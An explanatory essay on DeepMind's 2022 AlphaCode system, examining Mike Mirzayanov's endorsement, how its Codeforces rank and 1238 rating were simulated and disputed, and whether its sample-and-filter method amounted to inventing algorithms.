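# Mike Mirzayanov's verdict on AlphaCode and the Codeforces debate of 2022

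## What Mirzayanov said and what DeepMind announced

On 2 February 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced AlphaCode, a system that writes programs to solve programming contest problems. The announcement, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), quoted Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, the contest website on which DeepMind had tested the system. Mirzayanov said that "the results of AlphaCode exceeded my expectations". He had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require competitors to invent an algorithm as well as implement it, and he called inventing it "the most difficult part". He judged that AlphaCode had performed "at the level of a promising new competitor" and said he couldn't wait "to see what lies ahead".

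Mirzayanov's statement is four sentences long. How much he conceded in it depends on what contest problems require and how Codeforces scores the people who solve them.

### Contests, problems and ratings

Mirzayanov led the group of competitive programmers from Saratov State University in Russia that built Codeforces in 2009. Its first round, in February 2010, drew 175 participants. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's technical paper on the system, reports that the site had more than 500,000 active users and that its weekly contests attracted tens of thousands of them.

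Contest formats vary, but competitors typically get five to ten problems and a few hours to solve as many as they can. Each problem has a statement several paragraphs long. It usually opens with a short story that has no bearing on the task, then gives the task, the input and output formats, and the example tests, which are a few sample inputs with their correct outputs. Competitors submit programs to a server, which runs them on a larger set of hidden tests. A program counts as a solution only if it produces the right output on every hidden test within limits on time and memory. Competitors learn whether a submission passed, though not necessarily why it failed. If they solve a problem late or after incorrect submissions, they lose some of their standing, a loss called the penalty.

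Codeforces gives competitors a rating similar to the Elo rating in chess and updates it after each rated contest they take part in. A competitor rated below 1200 has the title "newbie", one rated from 1200 to 1399 is a "pupil", and the higher titles include several grades of master, up to "legendary grandmaster" at 3000. Problems also have ratings on the same kind of scale, from 800 for the easiest to 3500 for the hardest.

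The problem Backspace, which Li and colleagues reprint, helps show what Mirzayanov meant by inventing an algorithm. It is rated 1500, so it is not especially hard. The input is two strings of letters, s and t. Someone types s one letter at a time, but in place of any letter may press Backspace, which deletes the last remaining letter. The task is to decide whether the result can be t.

A solver can compare the two strings, s and t, from their last letters backwards. Trying every choice of which letters to replace would take too long, because a string of n letters allows $2^n$ choices and the strings in this problem run to 100,000 letters. If the current letters match, the solver moves one place back in both strings. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace instead of the current letter of s, which also removes the letter before it, so the solver skips two letters of s and compares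 again. Once every letter of t is matched, the answer is yes, because the typist can press Backspace in place of any letters left in s. If s runs out first, the answer is no.

The program is about twenty-five lines long. But the problem statement contains no hint about reading the strings backwards, and even a competitor who codes well won't solve the problem without that idea.

### The system and its test

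For each such problem, AlphaCode generates a very large number of candidate programs, called samples, using a language model, a neural network that generates text piece by piece. DeepMind trained the model first on public code from GitHub and then on past contest problems with human solutions. AlphaCode runs the samples on the problem's example tests and discards every one that fails, which removes about 99% of them (filtering). It then groups the remaining programs by how they behave on extra generated inputs (clustering) and submits one from each group, up to ten per problem.

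DeepMind applied this procedure to ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, after they had ended, and worked out where AlphaCode would have placed. Its average rank was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the median, and its estimated rating was 1238.

DeepMind's test only simulated participation in contests, but for a few days some Codeforces users expected AlphaCode to compete live. Una_Shem, who broke the news on the site's blog, wrote that "Terminator" was ready for the coming Round 770. Alexdat2000 (2022), announcing that round for 6 February, at first wrote that AlphaCode would take part, then removed the paragraph. A commenter replying on behalf of the organisers apologised for a miscommunication within the team and said a live test was unlikely at such an early stage. The three accounts through which DeepMind had submitted AlphaCode's programs did not compete.

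### The statement, claim by claim

Mirzayanov based his scepticism on a claim about contest problems, a subject few people know better. Li and colleagues make the same distinction, dividing the solution of a problem into understanding the statement, creating an efficient algorithm and implementing it. They call the step from understanding the statement to creating the algorithm "a great leap", and observe that in earlier work on code generation, researchers had mostly told the system what to implement. Earlier results also supported scepticism, since previous systems had solved only about 1 to 5% of the problems in existing collections of this kind.

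His surprise is harder to interpret because he did not say how well he had expected AlphaCode to do. We can tell that he changed his mind, but not by how much. A few solved problems would have ​exceeded his expectations if he had expected almost none, while a finish near the median would be a different sort of surprise if he had expected one in the bottom quarter.

"A promising new competitor" can be compared with AlphaCode's rating of 1238. That rating falls in the "pupil" band, the second lowest on the site, which is respectable for a person who has recently taken up contests. It is relative to people who enter contests, whom Li and colleagues describe as "a small and selected subset of all programmers". "Promising" is an odd word here because AlphaCode would not get better by practising, as a promising beginner does, but only if DeepMind built a better version. The adjective is therefore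 a guess about the research, and Mirzayanov's closing sentence, about what lies ahead, suggests that he meant it that way.

Put together, the statement implies an argument:

1. Even simple contest problems often require the solver to invent an algorithm.
2. A system that could only implement algorithms would therefore do badly in contests.
3. AlphaCode did about as well as a promising new competitor.
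4. So AlphaCode did something more than implement, and this is what Mirzayanov had thought out of reach.

Mirzayanov stated the first and third steps but left the second and fourth implicit, and he never said outright that AlphaCode had invented an algorithm. The word "often" weakens the argument, because if some simple problems need no invention, a system could get most of its successes from those and still place respectably. Li and colleagues report that AlphaCode tended to solve the easier problems in each contest, although it solved some harder ones, including one rated 1800. The overall rank doesn't show whether the problems it solved required invention, so someone has to read the programs to find out.

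### What he did not claim

In his statement, Mirzayanov did not compare AlphaCode with professional programmers or credit it with any strength on hard problems. DeepMind was also careful in its announcement, which put AlphaCode at about the level of the median competitor and "far from winning competitions". Some journalists overstated the result. In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) called the achievement astonishing but objected to a headline saying that DeepMind had declared its system as good as an average human programmer. He pointed out that DeepMind "made no such claim".

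The same mistake appears in an undated article from ITMO University in St Petersburg, where Mirzayanov taught. ITMO News reported that, according to the developers, AlphaCode's placing equalled the results of an average programmer. But the article also included a longer comment from Mirzayanov, more guarded than the one DeepMind printed. He said that AlphaCode's abilities were impressive and that it could solve contest tasks "of average complexity", which is a little generous, given that problem ratings run to 3500. He thought it safe to say that machines would not replace people in more complex programming, especially in actual industry work.

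He also said that contests suit this kind of research because they come with "a formal task, examples of solutions, and an automated assessment system". A programmer in a company seldom has all of these. Mirzayanov predicted that projects like AlphaCode would change programmers' tools, perhaps by adding assistants for routine and easy tasks to the software they already use. He confined his praise to contests in this comment, which counts against reading his February statement as a verdict on programming in general.

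### How much weight the endorsements bear

DeepMind chose Mirzayanov's statement and published it with its own result, and companies don't usually quote someone who was unimpressed in their announcements. Mirzayanov also hosted the test. Li and colleagues thank him for allowing them to evaluate AlphaCode on Codeforces, and they list no contribution from him to the system or the paper. He was therefore a knowledgeable outsider on how hard the problems are, but neither his statement nor the paper describes him checking how AlphaCode's rank was calculated.

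ITMO News reports that external experts assessed AlphaCode's ten best solutions, and mentions Mirzayanov in that connection. This looks like a misunderstanding. According to DeepMind, the "external assessment" of these programs consisted of submitting them to Codeforces, where the server ran them on the hidden tests.

ITMO News names one other person, Petr Mitrichev, whose endorsement DeepMind printed in the same announcement. Mitrichev is one of the most successful contest programmers ever, having won Google Code Jam and several Topcoder Opens and Facebook Hacker Cups. He said that contest problems demand both coding skill and creativity, and that he was "very impressed that AlphaCode could make progress in this area". He described the mechanism more specifically than Mirzayanov did, saying that the model used its understanding of the problem statement to produce code and to "guide its random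 exploration".

Mitrichev was less of an outsider. He worked at Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Li and colleagues thank him for helping to connect them with Codeforces and for lending his expertise to the paper. His own account differs slightly. Two days after the announcement, Mitrichev (2022) wrote in *An AlphaWeek*, a post on his blog, that he had seen AlphaCode's submissions a couple of days before publication but "was not involved in any other way". Perhaps he meant that he had no hand in building or testing the system, though most people would count helping to connect DeepMind with Codeforces as some involvement.

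Mitrichev's blog post is more informative than the endorsement because he read the programs for it. He discussed one that had to construct a string from the letters a and b. He found the first part meaningful and thought the model must have had a decent understanding of the problem statement to generate it. He could see no logical justification for the loop that followed. The program still passed because, when the first part left the string one letter short, the loop could add either letter to complete it.

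From this Mitrichev concluded that the model could translate instructions into code and could sometimes take small logical steps through exploration guided by the problem statement, which he thought was enough for easy problems in the site's lower divisions. He thought the work had advanced the state of the art "by leaps and bounds", but that "we're still very far from actually solving problems with ML models". If he read that program correctly, it gives little support to the fourth step of Mirzayanov's implied argument. AlphaCode's solution to Backspace, which Li and colleagues print, gives more support because it does compare the strings from the end, but two programs are limited evidence.

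When the journal *Science* published the AlphaCode paper on 8 December 2022, DeepMind revised its February announcement to mention the publication and described the changes as minor. Mirzayanov's main points were already in the original version, since Silicon Republic's news report on it, *AlphaCode*, quotes both his reason for scepticism and his line about a promising new competitor. GeekWire's December report on the paper also included a cautious remark that the remaining problems were "significantly harder than the problems we're currently solving".

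The argument on Codeforces started the day the news broke, under the post by Una_Shem, which received a score of more than 3,000 votes. Some readers doubted that the estimated rank was fair, and others doubted that generating programs in bulk and discarding nearly all of them had much to do with inventing algorithms. They disagreed even more about how soon, if ever, such a system would beat the site's best competitors.

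## How AlphaCode's contest rank was estimated and disputed

To estimate the rank that some of these readers doubted, DeepMind had to work out when AlphaCode would have submitted each program during a contest and what place the programs would have earned. Li and colleagues describe the procedure in an appendix to their paper, and several of the objections depend on its details.

### The simulated contests

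DeepMind tested AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests held from 1 to 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants, so it could not pick contests that suited the system. A commenter under Una_Shem's post wondered whether AlphaCode had already seen competitors' published solutions. It could not have seen solutions to these contests, because its training data stopped at 14 July 2021.

Li and colleagues assumed that 3,750 TPUv4 and 3,750 TPUv4i chips, two types of Google processor for neural networks, would generate samples throughout each contest while other machines ran them on the example tests. Because clustering works best when many samples have passed these tests, AlphaCode submitted its ten programs at three points rather than continuously. It submitted one at the first point, five at the second and the remaining four at the third.

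The three submission points came when 10%, 50% and 90% of the contest time had elapsed, or earlier if the number of samples passing the example tests reached 0.5%, 5% and 100%, respectively, of the number DeepMind normally used for clustering. That number was apparently 8,192, the setting the paper gives elsewhere, in which case about 41 passing samples would trigger the first submission.

Li and colleagues treated every contest as two hours long and added two minutes for clustering, so many of AlphaCode's solutions have a simulated time of 14, 62 or 110 minutes. The paper labels the percentages as time left in the contest, but these times fit only if the percentages are time elapsed. On easy problems, enough samples often survived almost at once, and the simulated time was 2 or 3 minutes.

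DeepMind then submitted the chosen programs to Codeforces, whose server judged them like any other submission. The researchers counted obviously wrong programs as failures without submitting them, which could only hurt the result. They scored each contest by its own rules, including penalties, and checked where that score would have ranked on the official scoreboard.

DeepMind ran this evaluation three times. AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 60.3% in the first run, 50.8% in the second and 51.9% in the third, and the mean of the three is the published 54.3%. The second and third runs used the same samples as the first, in a different order, with new inputs for clustering and a new random seed. So the results differed by almost ten points even though AlphaCode was choosing from the same programs each time. Fresh samples or a retrained model could have added to the spread, but DeepMind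 lacked the computing power to test this.

### How a few easy problems reached the median

In the first run, AlphaCode solved 15 problems within the ten-submission limit, an average of 1.5 per contest. Eleven of them were rated 1000 or lower, and the hardest was rated 1700. It solved 18 in the second run and 17 in the third. Li and colleagues mention a problem rated 1800 as an example of a harder one it solved, but AlphaCode solved it only in the third run, after 91 wrong submissions. Because this exceeded the limit, the solution did not count toward the 54.3%.

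How can one or two easy problems per contest put a system near the middle of the field? The answer lies in the penalty, which, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, explain, decides the order of contestants who have solved the same number of problems. Many people in a large contest solve only the first problem or two. Some of AlphaCode's results show how much this matters:

| Contest and run | Ratings of problems solved within the limit | Wrong submissions first | Simulated minute | Rank (top X%) |
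|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1608, first run | 800 | 0 | 2 | 46.3% |
| 1615, first run | 800 | 4 | 10 | 91.2% |
| 1615, second run | 800 | 0 | 2 | 47.2% |
| 1615, third run | 800 | 0 | 3 | 48.9% |
| 1623, first run | 800 and 1100 | 0 and 0 | 14 and 14 | 20.9% |
| 1618, first run | 800, 1300 and 1700 | 0, 8 and 1 | 4, 110 and 62 | 62.3% |

In contest 1608, AlphaCode solved one problem of the lowest difficulty on Codeforces and finished ahead of more than half the field. If it had submitted the same solution as late as possible, its rank would have been 95.7%, near the bottom. Submission time alone could therefore move its rank by about half the field.

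In contest 1615, AlphaCode solved the same problem in all three runs, but in the first run it submitted four wrong programs before the right one, and its rank dropped from just above the median to 91.2%. Li and colleagues calculate the same 91.2% with the time penalty at its minimum, so the drop came from the wrong submissions rather than the delay of a few minutes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on a later family of models, reports that regular Codeforces rounds deduct 50 points for each wrong attempt. The first problem of a round may be worth only 500 points, so four wrong attempts can remove a large part of its score.

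The last two rows of the table show how much AlphaCode's rank also depended on the other contestants. Solving two problems put it in the top 20.9% in one contest, while solving three, including one rated 1700, put it only in the top 62.3% in another, presumably because most people there had solved more. In the second run of contest 1618, AlphaCode solved one more problem, rated 800, and moved up to the top 32.1%.

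### Hardware and the submission limit

AlphaCode's speed depended on the number of chips. Li and colleagues therefore bound its average rank between 48.4%, with the smallest possible time penalty in every contest, and 77.2%, with the largest. Their estimate of 54.3% is much closer to the favourable bound because, they say, people and AlphaCode both tend to submit early, especially on easy problems. That seems right, but it also means that the estimate applies to a system with 7,500 specialised processors. With far fewer, the same model would have found some solutions later and ranked lower.

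DeepMind set the ten-submission limit itself, and Codeforces has none. In the second and third runs, the researchers also let AlphaCode exceed the limit, while still counting the penalty for wrong submissions. Its average rank was then 48.8%, and it made an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem, compared with 2.4 under the limit. It solved one problem, rated 800, only after 345 wrong submissions. Li and colleagues concede that people do not compete this way.

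Lifting the submission limit improved AlphaCode's average rank in the second and third runs by about two and a half percentage points, from about 51.3% to 48.8%. Comparing 48.8% with the overall average under the limit, 54.3%, overstates the gain, because the 54.3% includes the weak first run, for which DeepMind did not track unlimited submissions. Late solutions after dozens of failures earn few points, and the limit made less difference to the rank than one might expect.

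### The rating of 1238 and the "top 28%"

To turn places into a rating, DeepMind had to imitate the site's own version of the Elo system. Zheng and colleagues give the basic formula. The probability that a contestant rated $r_i$ finishes ahead of one rated $r$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(r-r_i)/400}}$$

so a contestant with a 200-point advantage finishes ahead about 76% of the time. Adding up this probability over everyone else in the contest gives the number of people who should finish ahead of someone rated $r$. A contestant who places better than that gains rating, and one who places worse loses it.

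Li and colleagues wrote their own version of the calculation and checked it by recomputing the ratings of real participants. The results were within 15 points of the actual ratings. They then calculated the rating AlphaCode would have had if it had entered the ten contests in order and finished in its estimated places. They did this for each of the three runs, and the average rating was 1238.

AlphaCode's rating of 1238 was higher than that of 72% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months. The paper therefore puts it in the "top 28%" of recent users, but it also puts AlphaCode in the top 54.3% of contestants. The figures differ because they describe different groups. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger competitors enter contests more often, so they make up a larger share of any one contest than of recent users overall.

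A hypothetical example shows how this could account for the whole gap. Suppose that 28 strong users enter every contest and 72 weaker ones each enter one in three. A typical contest then has 28 strong entrants and 24 weaker ones. Someone who ranks just behind all the strong users is in about the top 28% of users, but only in about the top 54% of entrants. DeepMind's announcement sensibly used the rank among entrants, which is the relevant figure for how AlphaCode would have done in a contest.

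### The objections on Codeforces

One commenter under Una_Shem's post advised readers to be skeptical of the rating, because AlphaCode had probably received no time penalty and could submit up to ten quite different programs until one passed. Another replied that the paper did take time into account. The paper also counts wrong submissions, so the first commenter was mistaken about the procedure. A stronger objection would have been that the penalties depended on a simulated clock and an enormous number of chips.

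The second dispute was about a website where DeepMind displayed AlphaCode's programs and marked which were correct. A commenter copied seven of the programs marked correct and submitted them to Codeforces, which accepted one. Someone replied that this more or less invalidated the paper's whole claim. Others pointed out that the marks on the website and the contest rank came from different tests.

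The website's marks relied on CodeContests, DeepMind's collection of problems and tests for training and evaluating the system. Codeforces does not fully display tests longer than about 400 characters, so the collection lacked many of the large inputs that expose slow programs. Li and colleagues knew about this gap. They examined one accepted program for each of 50 problems that one of their models had supposedly solved, and found that 4% were wrong and 46% were either wrong or too slow.

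At that rate, nearly four of the commenter's seven programs should have passed. Only one did, although seven is a small sample and the commenter did not explain how the programs were chosen. This is a reason to be wary of results DeepMind measured on its own collection, such as the 34.2% of problems AlphaCode solved in one part of it. The rank is not in doubt for this reason, because Codeforces judged the programs for the ten contests with its full tests.

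Commenters also suspected that AlphaCode's solution to Backspace, the problem about comparing two strings from the end, was too slow. The program stores the letters in Python lists and repeatedly removes the first item, which forces Python to shift all the remaining items by one. For a string of 100,000 letters, this could mean billions of shifts, and the time limit is two seconds. One commenter argued that if DeepMind had counted such a program as correct, its results were much less significant, because contest programming is mostly about finding a fast enough method.

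Another commenter replied that the user benq had resubmitted the program to Codeforces and that it finished in time. Somebody else confirmed that Python moves the whole list at each removal, but suggested that the computer moves blocks of memory fast enough for it not to matter. Backspace had no bearing on the rank, because it is rated 1500 and AlphaCode solved no problem with that rating in the ten contests.

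### What a live contest would have tested

The more serious reservations are in the paper itself. One concerns hacking, which on Codeforces means finding an input that breaks another competitor's program. Hacks earn points in some contests. AlphaCode hacked nobody. It also submitted its programs after the contests, so it got immediate notice of errors that a live competitor might discover only after being hacked. Li and colleagues do not think this made a significant difference.

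They are probably right about most contests, but Round 770, which some users had expected AlphaCode to enter, was an exception. Under Alexdat2000's announcement, commenters complained that the preliminary tests for the first problem were too weak. One wrote that so many wrong programs got through that some participants earned more from hacking than from solving the problem. Since AlphaCode depended so heavily on first problems, its result in a round like this could have been quite different from its result in the simulation.

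The other reservation is about problems with more than one right answer. If a problem asks for any list of numbers with a certain property, a correct program may print a different list from the one in the example, and AlphaCode's filter would then reject the program. To avoid this, DeepMind replaced the example outputs in such problems with the ones that human solutions most often produced. Davis, who thanks Yujia Li and David Choi for explaining the point to him, describes the filter as also comparing AlphaCode's output with that of successful submissions. Either way, the system benefited from other people's solutions, which competitors can't see during a contest.

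The change affected about five of the problems that AlphaCode solved. The main text of the paper calls this a slight advantage, which may understate it. AlphaCode solved only 23 different problems across all three runs, including those that took more than ten submissions. In contest 1608 it solved only one problem, without which it would have ranked near the bottom. The altered outputs would have helped more if the five affected problems included any like that one.

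Entering a live contest would have removed both of these doubts, along with any about the simulated clock. Li and colleagues call a live contest "an unbiased evaluation", but they considered it too complex and unstable for regular testing. About half an hour before one such contest, Round 770, a commenter noticed that none of AlphaCode's three accounts had registered, but people were still asking afterwards how it had done.

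Before the organisers dropped the idea, a commenter defending the round against suspicions of cheating wrote that nobody seriously expected AlphaCode to solve more than one problem, "if that". The prediction was not far from the paper's own results. In six of the ten contests of the first run, AlphaCode had solved exactly one problem within the limit.

### Speed, difficulty and the rank

Later researchers have had the same difficulties with much stronger models. Zheng and colleagues tested five models on Codeforces contests from 2025. Changing the order of a model's correct and incorrect submissions changed its rating by up to 394 points, and repeating the test on the same contests changed one model's average rating by 349. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports a model that performed above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems. DeepMind's evaluation was careful by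 these standards. It used a fixed rule to order submissions, included every large contest in the period and reported all three runs. Even so, the last two digits of AlphaCode's estimated rating of 1238 mean little.

Speed is harder to deal with because researchers disagree about whether it should count. The Codeforces user Chilli, who reconstructed the rating of AlphaCode's successor, AlphaCode 2, in December 2023, thought that a machine's advantage in speed was in some sense fair. But he also showed that the advantage could be large. In one round AlphaCode 2 performed at a rating of 2196, although contestants rated as low as 1640 had solved the same problems. *CodeElo* (2025), a later test of language models, assumed that every model submits in the first minute and gave no time penalty.

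*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) leaves speed out and rates a model by the difficulty of the problems it solves, since a contestant has about a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. Li and colleagues provide enough data for a rough estimate of this kind. On the later of DeepMind's two sets of unseen problems, AlphaCode's largest model solved 69.5% of those rated 800 to 1100 and 35.4% of those rated 1200 to 1500, so the 50% mark should lie a little below 1200. On the earlier set the figures were 62.4% and 17.3%, which puts the mark nearer 1050. Both estimates are somewhat too high because the tests were weak.

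Without its speed, AlphaCode would probably have rated lower than 1238, but perhaps by only 50 to 200 points, and it would still have been a beginner of some ability. This fits Mirzayanov's phrase about a new competitor reasonably well. The rank supports the conclusion that AlphaCode could solve the easiest one or two problems in a typical contest, often within minutes, under a scoring system that rewards solving easy problems quickly.

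## Whether sampling and filtering amounted to inventing algorithms

AlphaCode earned its rank mostly on easy problems, but Mirzayanov thought that even those often require competitors to invent an algorithm. If AlphaCode invented any, it did so by generating a huge number of programs for each problem, sometimes a million or more, and discarding nearly all of them. ITMO News described this procedure as trial and error.

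### How AlphaCode arrived at ten programs

DeepMind first trained the model on 715 GB of public code from GitHub, about 86 million files in twelve programming languages. During this pre-training, the model mainly learned to predict how a file continues, a few characters at a time. Nobody gave it rules about how programs work. In a *Science* commentary quoted by GeekWire, the computer scientist J. Zico Kolter said this was perhaps the most surprising thing about AlphaCode, which had learned the structure of programs "by simply observing lots of existing code".

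Pre-training alone achieved little. Li and colleagues tested a pre-trained model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on the earlier of their two sets of unseen problems, and it solved none of them in 13,000 attempts at each. They then fine-tuned their models by training them further on a narrower kind of data, 13,328 contest problems with an average of more than 900 human submissions each. Many of these submissions were wrong. The researchers labelled each one as correct or incorrect so that the model could learn from both, and they always asked for a correct one when generating samples.

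Samples are useful only if they differ from one another, so DeepMind varied the prompts. Half the samples were in Python and half in C++. DeepMind also put a random difficulty rating and random topic tags above the problem statement. Codeforces adds tags such as "greedy" or "number theory" after a contest to indicate which techniques might help.

The tags affected which algorithm the model produced. In one problem, the input is a prime number P of at least 5, and the task is to find two different numbers from 2 to P that leave the same remainder when they divide P. The numbers 2 and P − 1 always work, because each leaves a remainder of 1. With the tag "number theory", the model produced 29 correct programs, 12 of which printed this answer without searching. With the tag "brute force", it produced 9 correct programs, only 3 of which avoided a search. A commenter under Una_Shem's post compared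 the random tags to human brainstorming. The comparison is a good one, since giving the billion-parameter model a problem's true tags worked no better than giving it different random ones for each sample.

AlphaCode then filtered out the samples that failed the example tests. On average, only 0.73% of samples from DeepMind's largest model, which had 41 billion parameters, passed, and for about 8% of problems none of a million samples did.

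Thousands of programs could still remain, many of them the same solution written differently. To cluster them, DeepMind trained a second model to generate test inputs. DeepMind then ran the remaining programs, up to a fixed maximum, on 50 of these inputs and grouped the programs whose outputs agreed. AlphaCode submitted one program from the largest group, one from the next largest, and so on. This method doesn't require knowing the right outputs. A large group is more likely to be correct because correct programs tend to agree, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

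### What each stage contributed

Li and colleagues measured how many of the earlier set's 117 problems each version of the system solved with ten submissions. All the versions below used filtering. "Improved training" stands for five changes, including the correctness labels and the random tags.

| Version | 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, plain fine-tuning | 6.7% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
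| 1 billion, improved training | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| 1 billion, improved training and clustering | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |
| 41 billion, improved training | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 41 billion, improved training and clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

Li and colleagues found that without filtering, the solve rate stayed flat as the number of samples grew, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no better than ten picked from a thousand. Clustering raised the solve rate by a few percentage points at the larger sample sizes. The system still solved far fewer problems than it would have by submitting every sample, so it often generated a correct program but failed to pick it.

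With filtering, the solve rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, although the gains shrink. For the largest model without clustering, successive tenfold increases added 7.0, 4.3 and 3.6 percentage points.

### Monkeys typing Hamlet

Davis admired AlphaCode but saw in it "a substantial component of monkeys typing Hamlet". He wrote that DeepMind had trained the monkeys remarkably well but still needed a lot of them. He did not think this was unfair, but he drew two conclusions from it.

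One was that the number of samples needed probably grows exponentially with the length of the program. AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve 34% of problems whose solutions run to about 20 lines. A 200-line program, which Davis gave as the length of a standard assignment in a second-year computer science class, might therefore need $10^{60}$. That figure follows if each line independently has a one in two chance of being right. A correct 20-line program then turns up about once in $2^{20}$ samples, or roughly a million, and a correct 200-line program about once in $2^{200}$, or roughly $10^{60}$. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson updated his otherwise admiring blog post, *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, to say that a colleague had made a similar point.

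Davis also concluded that AlphaCode depended completely on the example tests. Human competitors find examples helpful, but they could usually succeed without them with a little more work. Without them, AlphaCode would be "completely at a loss", and Davis estimated that its success rate would drop by a factor of about 100. He also pointed out that the filter was ordinary hand-written code with little or no machine learning. On this view, the people who wrote the examples supplied much of the judgement about which programs were good.

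Commenters on Codeforces found programs that seemed to support this. One read AlphaCode's submissions to problems rated above 2000. For a problem about mines that explode after a delay, the program didn't use the delay, and the commenter had no idea what it was calculating. For another problem, the program had fixed answers for small inputs and did "something random for everything else". Someone else explained that when a problem is too hard for the model, the only samples that pass the filter match the example output for some irrelevant reason.

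That explanation seems right, and it also limits what we can learn from these programs. They passed a filter, so they may be quite unlike the model's typical attempts. A program that merely reproduces the example output will fail the hidden tests, so such luck explains some strange failures but not AlphaCode's successes.

### Does the number of samples explode?

Davis said that his extrapolation needed testing by experiment. The measurements in the table give two reasons to doubt it.

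Many problems needed far fewer than a million samples. With clustering, the largest model solved 21.0% of problems from a thousand samples, three-fifths as many as it solved from a million. Most of these solutions were presumably of ordinary length, so length alone can't have determined how many samples a problem needed.

Better models also need far fewer samples. The 41-billion-parameter model solved 23.9% of problems from 10,000 samples, about as many as the billion-parameter model solved from a million. In the reconstruction above, a better model would have a higher than one-half chance of getting each line right. If that chance were 99%, about one in seven samples would be a correct 200-line program. The number of samples needed would still grow exponentially with program length, but it would be small at 200 lines.

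For any given model, however, Davis's worry is justified. Li and colleagues concede that raising the solve rate takes exponentially more samples and that "the costs quickly become prohibitive". If the largest model had kept gaining 3.6 points for each tenfold increase in samples, it would have needed about a hundred billion samples per problem to solve half of them. Drawing more samples would not have improved AlphaCode's results much, though a better model might have.

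### Copied templates and copied ideas

A more basic suspicion was that AlphaCode had copied its solutions. In a popular comment under Una_Shem's post, one user observed that some of its programs contained human templates, the ready-made code that competitors paste into every submission. Another found a program with input-reading functions that looked copied from somebody's Python template, most of them never used.

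Li and colleagues had checked for copying by taking 50 C++ and 50 Python solutions by AlphaCode and finding the longest stretch of text each shared with the training data. Human solutions to the same problems overlapped about as much. The average overlap was slightly longer for AlphaCode, but very long overlaps were more common among the human solutions. Most of the shared text was code for reading input, as the commenters had noticed. The researchers also broke 50 of AlphaCode's solutions down into the fragments they shared with the contest data, and found no evidence of copied core logic.

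The AlphaCode team also tested whether old solutions could solve new problems unchanged. They ran one solution from each training problem on the unseen problems, and none worked. When they instead split the problems into training and test sets at random, recycled solutions solved 4.1% of the test problems, so the strict separation by date clearly mattered. These results rule out wholesale copying, but AlphaCode may still have adapted familiar techniques to new problems, as human competitors do all the time.

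The news report in *Science*, which Digital Scholarship excerpted, went further and described AlphaCode as having generated "something new", with a creativity that surprised Kevin Ellis, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The absence of copying does not establish that creativity, since a program can consist of new code and still contain no idea beyond those suggested by the problem statement.

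### Whether the model read the problem

AlphaCode's success depended on the exact wording of a problem, which suggests that it did more than generate every standard program for a type of problem and leave the rest to the filter. Li and colleagues tested the effect of wording with a simplified version of a problem called Cherry, which asks for the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list. They found that 17.1% of the billion-parameter model's samples were correct. When they changed "maximum" to "minimum" in the statement, the figure fell to 0.1%.

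The researchers apparently kept marking the model's programs against the original task, so the collapse shows that the model stopped writing programs for the maximum when the statement no longer specified it. It does not show that the model could not find a minimum. A wordier statement of the original task made little difference, with 19.4% correct.

Other tests were less favorable to AlphaCode. When the researchers removed the task description and left only the input and output specification and the examples, the model still solved 6.9% of problems, compared with 13.8% with the full text. The output specification often restates what to compute, so the model still had some information about the task, but it could evidently do a good deal with partial information. The Cherry test also did not change the layout of the input. Davis had noticed that the input for every problem he looked at began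 with the number of test cases, and he suspected that AlphaCode might fail if this convention changed.

### Two problems and their solutions

In Aaronson's favourite example, n singers live in n towns arranged in a circle. Each singer visits every town in order, starting at home. Singer i performs for $a_i$ minutes in the first town, $2a_i$ in the second, and so on up to $na_i$. The input gives the total concert time $b_i$ in each town i, and the task is to recover the $a_i$ or report that no positive whole numbers fit.

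This is a system of n equations, and n can be 40,000. The textbook method, Gaussian elimination, takes a number of steps proportional to $n^3$, which is far too many. But there is a shortcut. Let S be the sum of all the $a_i$. Between one town and the next, every singer's concert gets longer by one multiple of their own number, except for the singer who lives in the new town, whose concert drops from $na_i$ to $a_i$. So

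$$b_i - b_{i-1} = S - n\,a_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{S - b_i + b_{i-1}}{n}$$

and S is the sum of all the $b_i$ divided by $n(n+1)/2$. AlphaCode's Python program, which Li and colleagues print, computes exactly this.

The statement of the singers problem doesn't hint at subtracting neighbouring totals, and a program would be unlikely to find the formula by luck. Aaronson compared the critics to people who meet a dog that can converse in English and complain about its grammar. The problem makes his impatience understandable, although subtracting neighbouring terms is a common trick that surely appeared many times in the training data.

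Mocha and Math, a problem rated 900, is harder to interpret. It uses the bitwise AND of two numbers, which compares them in binary and keeps a 1 only where both have a 1, so the result is never larger than either number. The input is a list of up to 100 numbers. Each move replaces every number in a chosen stretch of the list with the AND of itself and the number at the mirrored position in that stretch. The task is to make the largest number in the list as small as possible, using any number of moves.

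The key insight is that the answer is the AND of the whole list, because repeated moves can remove every binary 1 except those that all the numbers share. When Li and colleagues rewrote the task to ask for the AND directly, the share of correct samples from the billion-parameter model rose from 12.25% to 55.53%. It rose at least threefold in each of the five problems they simplified, in one case from under 1% to 85%. Finding the insight was therefore a large part of the difficulty, though the rewriting also removed a confusing story.

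If the coding was about equally hard either way, the two percentages suggest that the model found a workable approach to Mocha and Math in roughly one in five samples, far more often than monkeys at typewriters would. Davis's factor of 100 also looks too high for easy problems, since ten unfiltered samples would include a correct one about 73% of the time.

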